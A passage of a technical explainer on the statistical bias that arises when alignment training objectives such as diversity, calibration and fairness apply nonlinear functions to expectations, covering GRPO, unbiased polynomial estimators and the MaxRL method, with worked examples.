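# Stochastic Optimization of Alignment Objectives That Are Nonlinear Functions of Expectations

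## Objectives that apply a nonlinear function to an average

Stochastic optimization adjusts a system's parameters using random samples when the quantity to improve is an average over too many cases to compute exactly. Nearly all language model training works this way. So does most alignment training, which tries to make models behave as people intend. A developer typically scores individual answers and adjusts the model to raise the average score. Some alignment goals cannot be scored one answer at a time because they depend on many outputs together. Examples include whether a model gives varied answers, whether it is right 80 percent of the time when it states 80 percent confidence, and whether it serves two groups of users equally well. The formulas for these set-level objectives usually take an average and then square it, divide by it, or take its logarithm or absolute value, which breaks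 a property that the standard training method depends on.

### Averages, samples and gradients

The expectation of a random quantity X, written E[X], is its average over its whole distribution. The average of n draws approximates E[X] and varies from one batch of draws to the next. An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible batches equals the true value. Its variance is the average squared difference between the estimate and its mean. Using more data reduces variance, and so does averaging many independent estimates, but averaging estimates with the same bias leaves that bias unchanged.

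Stochastic gradient descent, which *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* (2018) traces to work by Robbins and Monro in 1951, repeats one small update:

θ ← θ − γv

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, γ is a step size, and v is an estimate of the gradient, the vector that gives the objective's slope with respect to each parameter. (To maximize an objective, the minus becomes a plus.) The estimate v is computed from a minibatch, a small sample from a very large set of examples. A single v may point well away from the true gradient, but if v is unbiased, the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

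An ordinary average meets this condition automatically because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. *Mutual Information Maximization for Simple and Accurate Part-Of-Speech Induction* (2018) states the condition for training data split into minibatches, where the gradients of the minibatch losses must average to the gradient of the full loss. The usual classification loss meets this requirement exactly, but the paper's information-theoretic objectives do not, because they apply logarithms to averages over the data.

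### Training a model on its own samples

A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response y given a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader or a program gives each one a reward r(x, y), and training raises the expected reward E[r(x, y)]. The model's parameters affect which responses appear but not the reward of a given response, so differentiating r with respect to the parameters provides no training signal.

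The way round it is a line of calculus, which Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, set out in its simplest form. Since the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, it follows that ∇π = π ∇log π. For a fixed prompt, then,

∇E[r] = Σ r ∇π = Σ π r ∇log π = E[r ∇log π(y | x)]

where the sums run over all possible responses. The last expression is an expectation over the model's own outputs, and anyone who can sample from the model can estimate it. The factor ∇log π(y | x) is the score function: the direction in parameter space that makes the response y more likely. The recipe is to sample some rollouts (complete responses), multiply each one's score function by its reward, and average. This is the policy gradient. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists its older names, among them the likelihood ratio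 method and REINFORCE. It is unbiased for any number of rollouts, even one.

The gradient estimate is also noisy. If every reward lies between 9 and 10, the update pushes the probability of every sampled rollout strongly upward, and the useful signal is the small difference between these pushes. Subtracting a baseline from each reward can reduce the variance considerably. The expected gradient stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on that rollout, because the score function has expectation zero. This follows from the fact that probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero.

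Proximal policy optimization, long the standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes this network as typically about as large as the model in training, and proposes to do without it. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of n rollouts for the same prompt and gives each one the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

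which then takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. As Zhou, Ye and colleagues recount in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular, and many later algorithms modify it.

Strictly, the group mean is not a permitted baseline, because it includes the reward the trainer subtracts it from. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean gives exactly (n − 1)/n times the result of subtracting the mean of the other n − 1 rewards, which is a permitted baseline. This constant factor only rescales the step size, so using the group mean does no harm.

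Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the objective. Davis and Recht derive the new objective for rewards that are simply right or wrong. In the idealized case of a large group, it is the average over prompts of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the model's probability of answering that prompt correctly, instead of the average of p. A prompt that the model solves half the time gets weight 2, while one that it solves once in a hundred attempts gets weight of about 10. So a widely used algorithm already optimizes a nonlinear function of an expectation, though its designers got there by normalizing rewards, not by choosing that function. Davis and Recht say they do not know why it should be a good one.

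Clipping is another source of bias in practical systems. The software that generates rollouts often runs a slightly older or numerically different copy of the model. Trainers correct for the mismatch with probability ratios, which they then clip to keep them in bounds. Han and Hu analyse the bias that can result, which arises even when the objective is a plain expected reward with no squares or logarithms.

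### Three forms of objective

Wang, Fang and Liu (2014), in *Stochastic Compositional Gradient Descent*, point out that ordinary training relies on the objective being linear in the sampling probabilities. An expected reward is linear because each response contributes its probability times its reward, regardless of the other responses. Three common forms of objective lack this property.

The simplest is a function of one overall average:

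g(E[X])

The gradient of g(E[X]) is g′(E[X]) ∇E[X] by the chain rule. A minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of ∇E[X], but g′(E[X]) depends on E[X], which, as Wang and colleagues point out, is unknown and can only be evaluated with noise. Replacing E[X] with the average of n samples gives the plug-in estimator. Blanchet, Glynn and Pei (2019) treat this case as their leading example in *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo*, noting that the plug-in estimate converges to the right value as n grows but is generally biased at any fixed n.

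A second form applies the function separately for each prompt and then averages:

E over prompts x of g(E[X | x])

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) study this form in general in *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent for Conditional Stochastic Optimization*. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a language-model example. The objective there is the average of log p(x) over prompts, where p(x) is the probability of success on prompt x, rather than the average of p(x). The logarithm weights each prompt's gradient by 1/p(x), so a prompt with a 1 percent success rate counts a hundred times as heavily as it would under expected reward. But with eight rollouts, about 92 percent of groups for such a prompt contain no successes, which leaves the plug-in estimate of 1/p(x) undefined.

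This form is harder than g(E[X]) because it has a separate average for every prompt. A training run may visit each prompt only a few times, and samples for one prompt need not help estimate the average for another. In g(E[X]), every batch carries information about the single unknown average, so a trainer can keep a running estimate from step to step. Hu and colleagues note that methods that exploit this single-average structure do not carry over directly.

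The last form is a ratio of expectations:

E[Y] / E[X]

The ratio of two sample means is a biased estimate of the ratio of their expectations, as *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022) shows by expanding the ratio as a series. The ratio of expectations also has the form g(E[X]), where X is a pair of quantities and g divides the first average by the second. Every average over a subgroup is such a ratio. For example, the mean reward among users of group A equals the expected value of "reward if the user is in A, otherwise zero", divided by the probability that a user is in A. In a minibatch the denominator is random, and it is zero when the batch contains no users from A. Ratios also arise far from language models, as in the gradient of a measure of financial risk in *Multi-level Monte-Carlo Gradient Methods for Stochastic Optimization with Biased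 Oracles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

### Diversity, calibration and fairness as formulas

For diversity, let p(z) be the probability that the model's final answer to some prompt is z. It may seem odd to call this unknown, given that a language model computes probabilities for a living. What the model can compute is the probability of one complete response, reasoning included. The probability of an answer is the sum over every chain of reasoning that ends in it, and Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, make the size of that sum their central difficulty. In practice p(z) is an expectation for sampling to estimate: the average of an indicator that equals 1 when the answer is z and 0 otherwise. Two common measures of diversity, with the inner expectation in bold, are

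probability that two draws agree = Σ **p(z)**²

entropy = −Σ **p(z)** log **p(z)**

with sums over all answers z. A model that always gives one answer has agreement 1 and entropy 0. A model that spreads itself evenly over four answers has agreement 1/4 and entropy log 4. Mohri and colleagues express a range of training goals as functions of this answer distribution. A linear function gives back ordinary reward training, and entropy gives diversity.

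For calibration, suppose the model attaches a confidence c to each answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is

E over c of | **E[correct | c]** − c |

The inner expectation is the model's accuracy among answers it gave with confidence c. If the model is right 60 percent of the time when it states a confidence of 0.9, the gap at that level is 0.3. This objective has the same form as the per-prompt objectives, with the confidence level in place of the prompt. A single batch may contain only one or two answers at a given level.

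For fairness between groups A and B, with r now any measured outcome, such as the quality of help a user receives, the gap is

| **E[r | A]** − **E[r | B]** |

The absolute value makes this formula nonlinear in the two averages. Without it, and with separate samples for each group, the formula would be one expectation minus another, and the usual gradient would work. But training on the signed difference would keep pushing it in one direction, past equality and towards favouring one group. Squaring the difference instead of taking its absolute value gives a smoother objective that is still nonlinear. If each batch mixes the groups in random proportions, both averages also become ratios.

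### The score of a set and the score of the distribution

"The model should give diverse outputs" can mean either that the sets of n outputs a user sees at a time should score well on average, or that the distribution the outputs come from should score well. The formulas for these two objectives can look almost the same.

An expected set score is an ordinary expectation, taken over sets of responses instead of single responses. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) gives the example of best-of-k, which samples k responses and keeps the best. With right-or-wrong rewards, its expected value is pass@k, the probability that at least one of the k responses is correct. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score a set by its average reward multiplied by the diversity of its reasoning strategies. For any such scoring rule, multiplying the set's score by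 the sum of the gradients of its members' log-probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient, because the score is computed from the sampled responses and not from the value of an expectation.

The simplest nonlinear function, g(m) = m², is enough to separate the two goals. Let each output have some property with probability p. The score of the distribution is p². The expected score of a set of n outputs, squaring the share that have the property, is

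p² + p(1 − p)/n

because the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance. Take p = 1/2 and n = 2. A quarter of sets have the property twice and score 1, half have it once and score 1/4, and a quarter score 0. The average is 3/8, while the distribution's score is 1/4. At n = 100 the two figures are 0.2525 and 0.25.

The difference can move the optimum. Suppose a trainer wants the property to appear in 30 percent of outputs and penalizes (m − 0.3)², in which only the m² term creates the difference. The distribution's penalty is smallest at p = 0.3, but the expected penalty on sets of two is smallest at p = 0.1. A run that computes the penalty on pairs and follows its unbiased policy gradient will therefore move toward 10 percent, because the gradient is unbiased for the expected penalty on pairs and not for the intended penalty. Hu and colleagues similarly describe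 their own method, with a fixed number of inner samples, as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on an approximation to the intended function.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) criticizes a line of research for the opposite mistake. That research optimizes the score of a policy's long-run distribution even when the policy will run only a few times, where the relevant objective is the expected score of the distribution those few runs produce. The two objectives are equal for a linear reward, but they differ for entropy or for distance from an expert's behaviour, and the best policy for one can be a poor policy for the other. The paper's bound on the resulting loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, so the mistake matters most when a policy gets a single trial, as with a trading strategy or a robot.

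Some quantities belong to both families. For example, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is a nonlinear function of p, but it is also an expectation over sets of k samples. Similarly, the probability that two draws agree is the expected value of a yes-or-no check on a pair. Entropy and the absolute gaps in calibration and fairness can't be written as expectations over sets of any fixed size. For calibration and fairness, people normally care about the whole distribution, because a claim that a deployed model is calibrated or treats two groups alike concerns everything it will output, not just batches of the size used in training.

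## Why the minibatch gradient is biased, and by how much

Take an objective g(m), where m = E[X] is a single average. A minibatch supplies n independent draws of X, and the plug-in estimator applies g to their mean, X̄. If g is a straight line, batches that overshoot m and batches that undershoot it cancel out. If g curves, they do not, and a Taylor expansion around m measures what remains:

g(X̄) ≈ g(m) + g′(m)(X̄ − m) + ½ g″(m)(X̄ − m)²

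Averaged over all possible batches, the middle term vanishes because X̄ has mean m. The average of (X̄ − m)² is the variance of X̄, which is Var(X)/n. So

plug-in bias ≈ g″(m) Var(X) / (2n)

The estimate is too high on average for a function that curves upward, such as a square, and too low for one that curves downward, such as a logarithm. This follows from Jensen's inequality and does not depend on the Taylor approximation. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) proves that the bias is nonzero for every strictly convex or strictly concave function whenever the estimate of the average has any noise.

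Suppose that a fraction p = 0.2 of a model's outputs have some property, and that the objective is g(p) = p². The plug-in estimator squares the share of n = 8 sampled outputs that have the property. Since g″ = 2 and Var(X) = p(1 − p) = 0.16, the bias is g″Var(X)/(2n) = 0.16/8 = 0.02. The estimator therefore averages 0.06, while the true value is 0.04. These figures are exact because the Taylor series of a square stops at the second-order term.

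### From the value to the gradient

Training uses the gradient, g′(m) ∇m. A policy-gradient trainer estimates ∇m by averaging Xᵢsᵢ over the batch, where sᵢ is the score function of output i, and estimates g′(m) by g′(X̄). Each estimate may be good by itself, but both come from the same eight outputs, so their errors move together. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together:

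gradient bias = (E[g′(X̄)] − g′(m)) ∇m + Cov(g′(X̄), estimate of ∇m)

Both terms are of order 1/n for a smooth g. In the example, g′(m) = 2m is linear, so the first term is zero and all of the bias comes from the covariance. The true gradient is 2p∇p = 0.4∇p. The score functions of outputs with the property average ∇p/p, so the estimated gradient is, on average, (2 E[X̄²]/p)∇p. Its coefficient is 2 × 0.06/0.2 = 0.6, which is 50% too large.

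Using one batch to estimate g′(m) and a separate batch to estimate ∇m removes the covariance. This gives exactly 0.4 for the square, but the first term remains for a function whose derivative is nonlinear.

Scoring the batch as a set instead gives an average gradient of 0.475, the slope of the expected set score, p² + p(1 − p)/n. So two reasonable-looking procedures give 0.6 and 0.475 on average from the same eight outputs, while the true gradient is 0.4.

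A biased estimator of an objective can still have an unbiased gradient. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) proves that this happens only if the estimator's bias is the same for all parameter values. This condition can hold when the samples come from a fixed dataset. For example, if a model's parameter θ should match the mean of some data, the squared gap (X̄ − θ)² is too high by Var(X)/n on average, but this excess depends only on the data, so it disappears on differentiation. When a language model is trained on its own outputs, the gradient is biased because changing the model's parameters changes p and therefore the variance p(1 − p).

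### Kinks and empty counts

The Taylor formula does not apply at the kink of an absolute value, where there is no second derivative. Suppose a model should answer "heads" half the time and does exactly that, so the true gap |p − 0.5| is zero. Any batch that does not split evenly gives a positive gap, and no batch gives a negative one to cancel it. The average measured gap is about 0.8 standard deviations of X̄, which shrinks only as 1/√n. Quadrupling the samples from 16 to 64 halves the bias, from 0.098 to 0.050, whereas for a smooth function it would cut the bias to a quarter.

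The bias is small far from the kink, because the absolute value is linear over nearly the whole range where X̄ falls. But a penalty on a gap pushes the model toward the kink, so the bias grows as training shrinks the gap.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, find the same behaviour in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. They train language models to sample from a distribution stated in the prompt. When the distance is measured from n samples and every possible outcome has a target probability of at least 1/n, even a model that samples perfectly has an average measured distance of order 1/√n. If the target has many rarer outcomes, a model that never produces them can have a lower average measured distance than a perfect one.

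A logarithm has no kink, but its curvature, −1/m², grows without limit as m approaches zero. For an answer with probability p, the Taylor formula becomes

bias of log(count/n) ≈ −(1 − p) / (2np)

which Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, derive for rewards based on how often an answer occurs in a group. The product np is the number of times the answer should turn up, so the estimate is good when that number is large. At p = 0.05 and n = 16 it is 0.8. The formula gives a bias of −0.59 on a true value of log 0.05 = −3.00.

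That figure still understates the problem, because the count is zero with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44 percent, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A zero count is possible at any n, so the plug-in estimator never has a finite average. Skipping batches with a zero count makes the bias positive, since the average over the rest is −2.50, which is half a unit too high. Adding a small constant to every count keeps the estimate finite but, as Mohri and colleagues point out, flattens the learning signal. With 64 rollouts, the Taylor bias shrinks to −0.15 and the chance of a zero count to 4 percent.

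### Why longer training does not help

Training settles where the average update is zero. If the updates are biased, that point is the optimum of a surrogate objective, and using smaller learning rates and more steps only brings training closer to it. Blanchet and colleagues describe the same problem in parallel computing, where splitting the work among many processors does not remove each processor's systematic error.

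The bias depends on how many samples go inside the nonlinear function. In the example above, squaring the estimates from eight groups of 8 outputs separately and then averaging still gives 0.06, while using all 64 outputs in one group gives 0.0425. Adding prompts to a batch or accumulating gradients over several groups therefore does not reduce the bias unless the trainer pools the counts.

Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, gave an early demonstration that this bias moves the optimum. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into another. For data made of zeros and ones, it reduces to |p − θ|, where p is the share of ones in the data and θ is the share the model predicts. The slope on any batch is +1 if θ is above that batch's share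 of ones and −1 if it is below. Training therefore settles at the median of the batch shares instead of their mean, p, which is the correct answer.

With p = 0.6 and batches of 6, the median is 2/3. With p = 0.9 and batches of 5, most batches (59 percent) contain only ones, so the model learns to predict a one every time. With batches of a single example, the learned probability ends at 0 or 1 whatever p is. Larger batches narrow the region where the gradient is badly wrong, but it remains badly wrong within that region. For p = 1/2, Bellemare and colleagues show that the average gradient is off by at least 1/6 whenever θ exceeds p by less than 1/√(8n).

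They also trained a network to predict a song's release year from its audio features. The sampled Wasserstein loss did significantly worse than their proposed replacement, the Cramér distance, which sums the squared differences between two cumulative distributions. Sampling noise in the data adds a constant to the Cramér distance, as with the squared gap above, so its gradient is unbiased.

A year later, Bińkowski and colleagues located the source of the bias more precisely for generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator learns from a second network, the critic, that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. They proved that the generator's minibatch gradient is unbiased at any batch size as long as the critic stays fixed. The bias arises when the critic is learned from a finite sample. They also proved that no estimator of the Wasserstein distance from a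 fixed number of samples can be unbiased in general.

Their most practical finding was about the Fréchet Inception Distance, a common score for generated images. The score should be close to zero between the training and test images of one dataset, but on the CIFAR-10 photographs it was about 8.1 with 10,000 images and still falling as the sample grew. In an example they constructed, the score reliably ranked two models in the wrong order even with 50,000 samples. It hardly varied between repetitions, so a practitioner who checked only the variance would have trusted it.

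Many practitioners kept using minibatch Wasserstein losses, and researchers later studied what those losses optimize. Fatras, Zine and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with minibatch Wasserstein*, showed that the minibatch gradients are unbiased estimates of the gradient of the average distance between two minibatches. This average stays above zero even when the two distributions are identical. *Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications* (2021), a follow-up, defined a debiased version that is zero when the distributions match and that outperformed the uncorrected losses in experiments. The debiased version still differs from the Wasserstein distance between the full distributions.

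### What larger groups cost

The bias shrinks as n grows, so a trainer can reduce it by drawing more rollouts per prompt. The theory of nested Monte Carlo, which covers averages that contain other averages, describes how the error depends on the number of rollouts. Suppose a trainer estimates the average of g(E[X | x]) over prompts x, using N prompts with n rollouts each, for a total of T = Nn rollouts. The mean squared error then has two parts, the ordinary noise from sampling N prompts and the squared bias. Rainforth and colleagues derive the rates below, up to constant factors, for functions with bounded slope (and, in the smooth case, bounded curvature too).

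| Function g | Mean squared error | Best split | Error at best split | Rollouts needed to halve the typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1/N | fixed n | 1/T | 4 times as many |
| Smooth | 1/N + 1/n² | N proportional to n² | 1/T^(2/3) | 8 times as many |
| With kinks | 1/N + 1/n | N proportional to n | 1/T^(1/2) | 16 times as many |

The last column follows from the one before it if we take the typical error to be the square root of the mean squared error. Rainforth and colleagues observed these rates in tests on a logarithmic objective with a known answer. When they held n fixed and raised only N, the estimate converged quickly to a wrong value.

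At realistic budgets, the best split used larger groups than the theory recommends. With a total of T = 1,000 samples, the error was lowest with about 32 outer samples and 32 inner samples for each. Even with T = 10 million, the best number of outer samples was about T^0.6, below the theoretical T^(2/3). If the objective is g of one overall average, with no separate average for each prompt, the error bound is lowest when the whole budget goes into a single group.

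Reducing the Taylor bias of log p to 0.01 takes about 950 rollouts per prompt at p = 0.05 and about 5,000 at p = 0.01, and a training run needs that many at every step. Corrections such as the jackknife reduce the bias with the same rollouts, which justifies their added complexity.

### Rollouts that count themselves

So far the count has come from samples independent of the output being scored, but in group-based training it often does not. If a rollout's reward depends on how common its answer is in a group that includes the rollout, that answer always appears at least once.

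When p = 0.05 and n = 16, as before, and one rollout has the answer in question, the other 15 contain 0.75 further copies on average. The measured frequency therefore averages 1.75/16, or 0.109, which is more than twice the true probability. The logarithm of the measured frequency averages −2.32, which is 0.68 above the true value of −3.00. The Taylor formula for an independent count instead gives an average 0.59 below the true value.

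The reversal is not specific to these numbers. Counting the rollout itself raises the expected frequency by (1 − p)/n, which raises the logarithm by about (1 − p)/(np). The curvature of the logarithm lowers it by half that amount, leaving a bias of about +(1 − p)/(2np), which is the Taylor bias with the opposite sign.

So the direction of the error depends on whether the group includes the scored rollout. Mohri and colleagues, who treat the count as an ordinary binomial count, warn that a reward equal to the logarithm of an answer's frequency penalizes rare answers too heavily and discourages exploration. If the group includes the scored rollout, the same reward is too high for rare answers, and a diversity bonus of −log p is too low, giving 2.32 to an answer that should get 3.00.

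A leave-one-out estimate removes the bias by scoring each rollout by the frequency of its answer among the other n − 1 rollouts. This frequency averages exactly p. The same method corrects the average slope in the earlier p² example to 0.4, because the whole error there arose from including each output in its own frequency estimate.

Leaving a rollout out of its own score does not fully remove the bias in GRPO, because GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. For ordinary rewards, this subtraction only rescales the update. Here, however, each rollout makes its answer look more common when the others are scored, which changes their rewards and therefore the group mean. Arabi and colleagues calculate the effect for their witness advantage, which rewards a rollout according to how far its answer's frequency falls short of a target. For a target split of 80/20 between two answers and groups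 of 8 rollouts, their formulas put the optimum at 80/20 with leave-one-out frequencies and no mean subtraction, at 85/15 once GRPO subtracts the mean, and at 90/10 if rollouts also count themselves. Mean subtraction and self-counting both shift the model toward the answer that is already more common. With groups of 64, the shift in total variation is at most 0.016 with leave-one-out frequencies and 0.032 with self-counting.

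Leaving the rollout out removes one problem but can again leave log p without a finite estimate. At p = 0.05, there is a 46 percent chance that none of the other 15 rollouts gives the answer, in which case the estimate is not finite.

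## What a fixed number of samples can optimize exactly

Scoring each rollout by the others gives an unbiased estimate for p² but not for log p. No other use of the same rollouts can remove the bias for log p, because the number of samples limits which functions an estimator can get right on average.

### Only polynomials have exact estimators

Let X be the number of samples, out of n, that have some property of probability p. An estimator assigns a value f(k) to each possible count k. Its average over all possible batches is

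E[f(X)] = Σ f(k) C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs from k = 0 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of p up to pⁿ. Whatever values f takes, the average is therefore a polynomial in p of degree at most n. Using the order of the samples as well as their count does not help, because averaging such an estimator over all orderings gives a function of the count with the same mean.

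Therefore, log p, 1/p and √p have no unbiased estimator at any fixed n. Neither does |p − 0.5|, because it has a kink at 0.5 and polynomials have no kinks.

Every polynomial of degree n or less does have an exact estimator. It is enough to find one for each power pᵐ and add them up. Pick m different samples in order: the chance that all of them have the property is pᵐ. A batch offers n(n − 1)…(n − m + 1) such picks, and in X(X − 1)…(X − m + 1) of them every sample has the property. The share

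X(X − 1)…(X − m + 1) / (n(n − 1)…(n − m + 1))

therefore averages exactly pᵐ. Mohri and colleagues prove this by summing over the binomial distribution, and add that no other unbiased estimator of pᵐ has a variance as low.

In the earlier example, with p = 0.2 and n = 8, the plug-in estimate of p² averaged 0.06 instead of 0.04. X averages 1.6 and X² averages 3.84, so X(X − 1) averages 2.24, and X(X − 1)/56 averages the correct 0.04. The plug-in estimator divides X² by 64 because it counts all 64 ordered pairs of samples, including the eight that pair a sample with itself. Both members of such a pair have the property with probability p rather than p², so leaving these pairs out removes the whole bias. The estimate from any one batch can still be poor. At p = 0.2, about half of all batches contain at most one sample with the property and give an estimate of zero.

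Statisticians call this kind of estimator a U-statistic: an average of some function over all subsets of m distinct samples. The probability that two draws agree, Σ p(z)², has one in the share of rollout pairs that give the same answer. So does pass@k. With X correct rollouts out of n, the share of k-subsets that contain at least one correct rollout is

1 − C(n − X, k) / C(n, k)

With one correct rollout out of 16 and k = 8, this formula gives 0.50, because half of all 8-subsets include the correct rollout. Substituting X/n = 1/16 for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 0.40. The first formula requires k ≤ n, consistent with the limit on the degree.

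If the objective is not fixed in advance, one can choose a polynomial, as Mohri and colleagues do for training on final answers. Their usual reward contains log p(z), which comes from comparing distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They find that the divergences that give a reward polynomial in p(z) correspond to the Tsallis entropies of whole-number order, a family of diversity measures that includes 1 − Σ p(z)². The estimators take a few multiplications per answer. The formula should use only the other n − 1 rollouts, because counting the rollout that receives the reward brings back the self-counting bias.

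### Every weighting has an objective

The same algebra applies to gradients. Suppose a trainer samples n rollouts for a prompt, grades each as correct or incorrect, and averages their weighted score functions. Each weight may depend on the rollout's own grade and on s, the number of correct rollouts among the other n − 1. A correct rollout has weight b_s, and an incorrect one has weight a_s.

The other rollouts are independent of the one in question. For a given s, the correct case contributes b_s ∇p on average and the incorrect case −a_s ∇p, because the two probabilities sum to one and their gradients cancel. Averaging over s gives an expected update of w(p) ∇p, where

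w(p) = Σ (b_s − a_s) C(n − 1, s) pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ

and the sum runs from s = 0 to n − 1. A sum of this form is a Bernstein polynomial, here of degree n − 1. The update is then an unbiased gradient of whatever function of p has w as its slope. Davis and Recht derive this result, and Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, proves it for algorithms that weight only the correct rollouts.

Designers usually choose such weights to reduce noise, but the weights also determine a surrogate objective. Davis and Recht use this to optimize a chosen function h. If h is a polynomial of degree n or less, some set of weights gives its slope exactly. For p², the difference b_s − a_s should be 2s/(n − 1), which is twice the leave-one-out frequency. For other smooth functions, they set b_s − a_s to the slope of h at s/(n − 1), which leaves an error of order 1/n. The best polynomial approximations have a smaller error, as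 the next section describes.

One simple algorithm averages the score functions of the correct rollouts and skips the prompt if there are none. In the notation above, b_s = n/(s + 1) and a_s = 0. Since n/(s + 1) times C(n − 1, s) equals C(n, s + 1), the sum collapses to

w(p) = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

The exact logarithm, log p, has slope 1/p. The algorithm's objective has this slope multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that a group of n rollouts contains at least one correct rollout.

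GRPO's weights come from dividing by the group's standard deviation. Their sum does not simplify in the same way, but the formula still gives exact values. As the group size grows, w(p) approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. On hard prompts, w(p) is well below this limit at practical group sizes. The table gives w(p) for groups of 16, along with the two limits.

| Method | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
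|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, limit of large groups | 10.1 | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| pass@16 | 13.8 | 7.4 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Average over correct rollouts | 14.9 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Exact logarithm | 100 | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |

With 16 rollouts, GRPO's weight never exceeds √15, or about 3.9, however hard the prompt. The weight also rises again for easy prompts, so a prompt that the model solves 95 percent of the time gets the same weight as one it solves 5 percent of the time. Training on pass@16 instead gives hard prompts a large weight, but it gives almost no weight to prompts that the model solves at least half the time.

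### MaxRL

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* builds a training method, MaxRL, on the average over correct rollouts. Its starting point is the series

log p = −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ / k,  for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k rollouts all fail, or 1 − pass@k. Taking gradients,

∇log p = Σ (1/k) ∇pass@k

The logarithm is a blend of pass@k for every k, with weights proportional to 1/k. Keeping only the first term gives ordinary expected reward, and keeping the first n gives an objective of degree n, the highest degree that n rollouts can estimate without bias.

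The central theorem is that averaging over the correct rollouts does exactly this. If a group has at least one correct rollout, its correct rollouts are independent draws from the model's distribution over correct rollouts, and their score functions average ∇p/p, which is ∇log p. A group has a correct rollout with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and otherwise contributes nothing. The expected update is therefore

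(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ∇p / p = ∇p × (1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹)

by the formula for a geometric series, and each term (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p is the gradient of pass@k divided by k.

Extra rollouts therefore bring the MaxRL objective closer to the logarithm as well as reducing noise, whereas in ordinary policy gradients for expected reward they only reduce noise. At p = 0.05, the weight is 11.2 with 16 rollouts and 19.97 with 128, compared with 20 for the exact logarithm. At p = 0.01 with 16 rollouts, it is 14.9 compared with 100, so the objective is still far from maximum likelihood for very hard prompts.

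The practical algorithm adds a baseline. It gives each rollout the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group mean

which is GRPO's formula with the mean in place of the standard deviation. It makes no update when every rollout fails. This last step changes the objective slightly. The baseline subtracts the average score function of the whole group, which has mean zero over all groups. It does not have mean zero over the groups that remain after the algorithm drops the failures, and the difference is exactly the last term of the sum above. The algorithm therefore optimizes the series up to order n − 1, and at p = 0.05 and n = 16 the weight drops from 11.2 to 10.7. Keeping the baseline for failed groups would restore the missing term, but dropping it worked better in the experiments.

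### How MaxRL performed

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, allows a direct check of the theory because an image classifier computes the probability p of the correct label, and the usual classification loss optimizes log p exactly. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch with this loss and compared them with networks that only sampled labels and received a reward of 1 for a correct one. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL came close to the exact loss. Expected-reward training made almost no progress. An untrained network is right about once in a thousand tries, and after 1,500 steps of this training the success rate was still below 0.3 percent on a sample of 1,000 images. GRPO did better with more samples but stayed behind MaxRL.

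For a task without an exact alternative, a transformer with about 3 million parameters was trained to find paths through 17 × 17 mazes, using a million mazes and starting with a short supervised phase. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward, so it optimizes expected reward. After 9,000 steps, RLOO with 128 rollouts per maze was still worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 was worse than MaxRL with 16.

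A cheaper maze experiment, with 128 rollouts and smaller batches, added PKPO, Walder and Karkhanis's algorithm for optimizing pass@k at one chosen k. The next experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to see what happens when data are scarce. A language model with 360 million parameters went through the same training problems up to 50 times, with 128 rollouts per problem. The success rates, in percent, were:

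| Method | Maze, pass@1 | Maze, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
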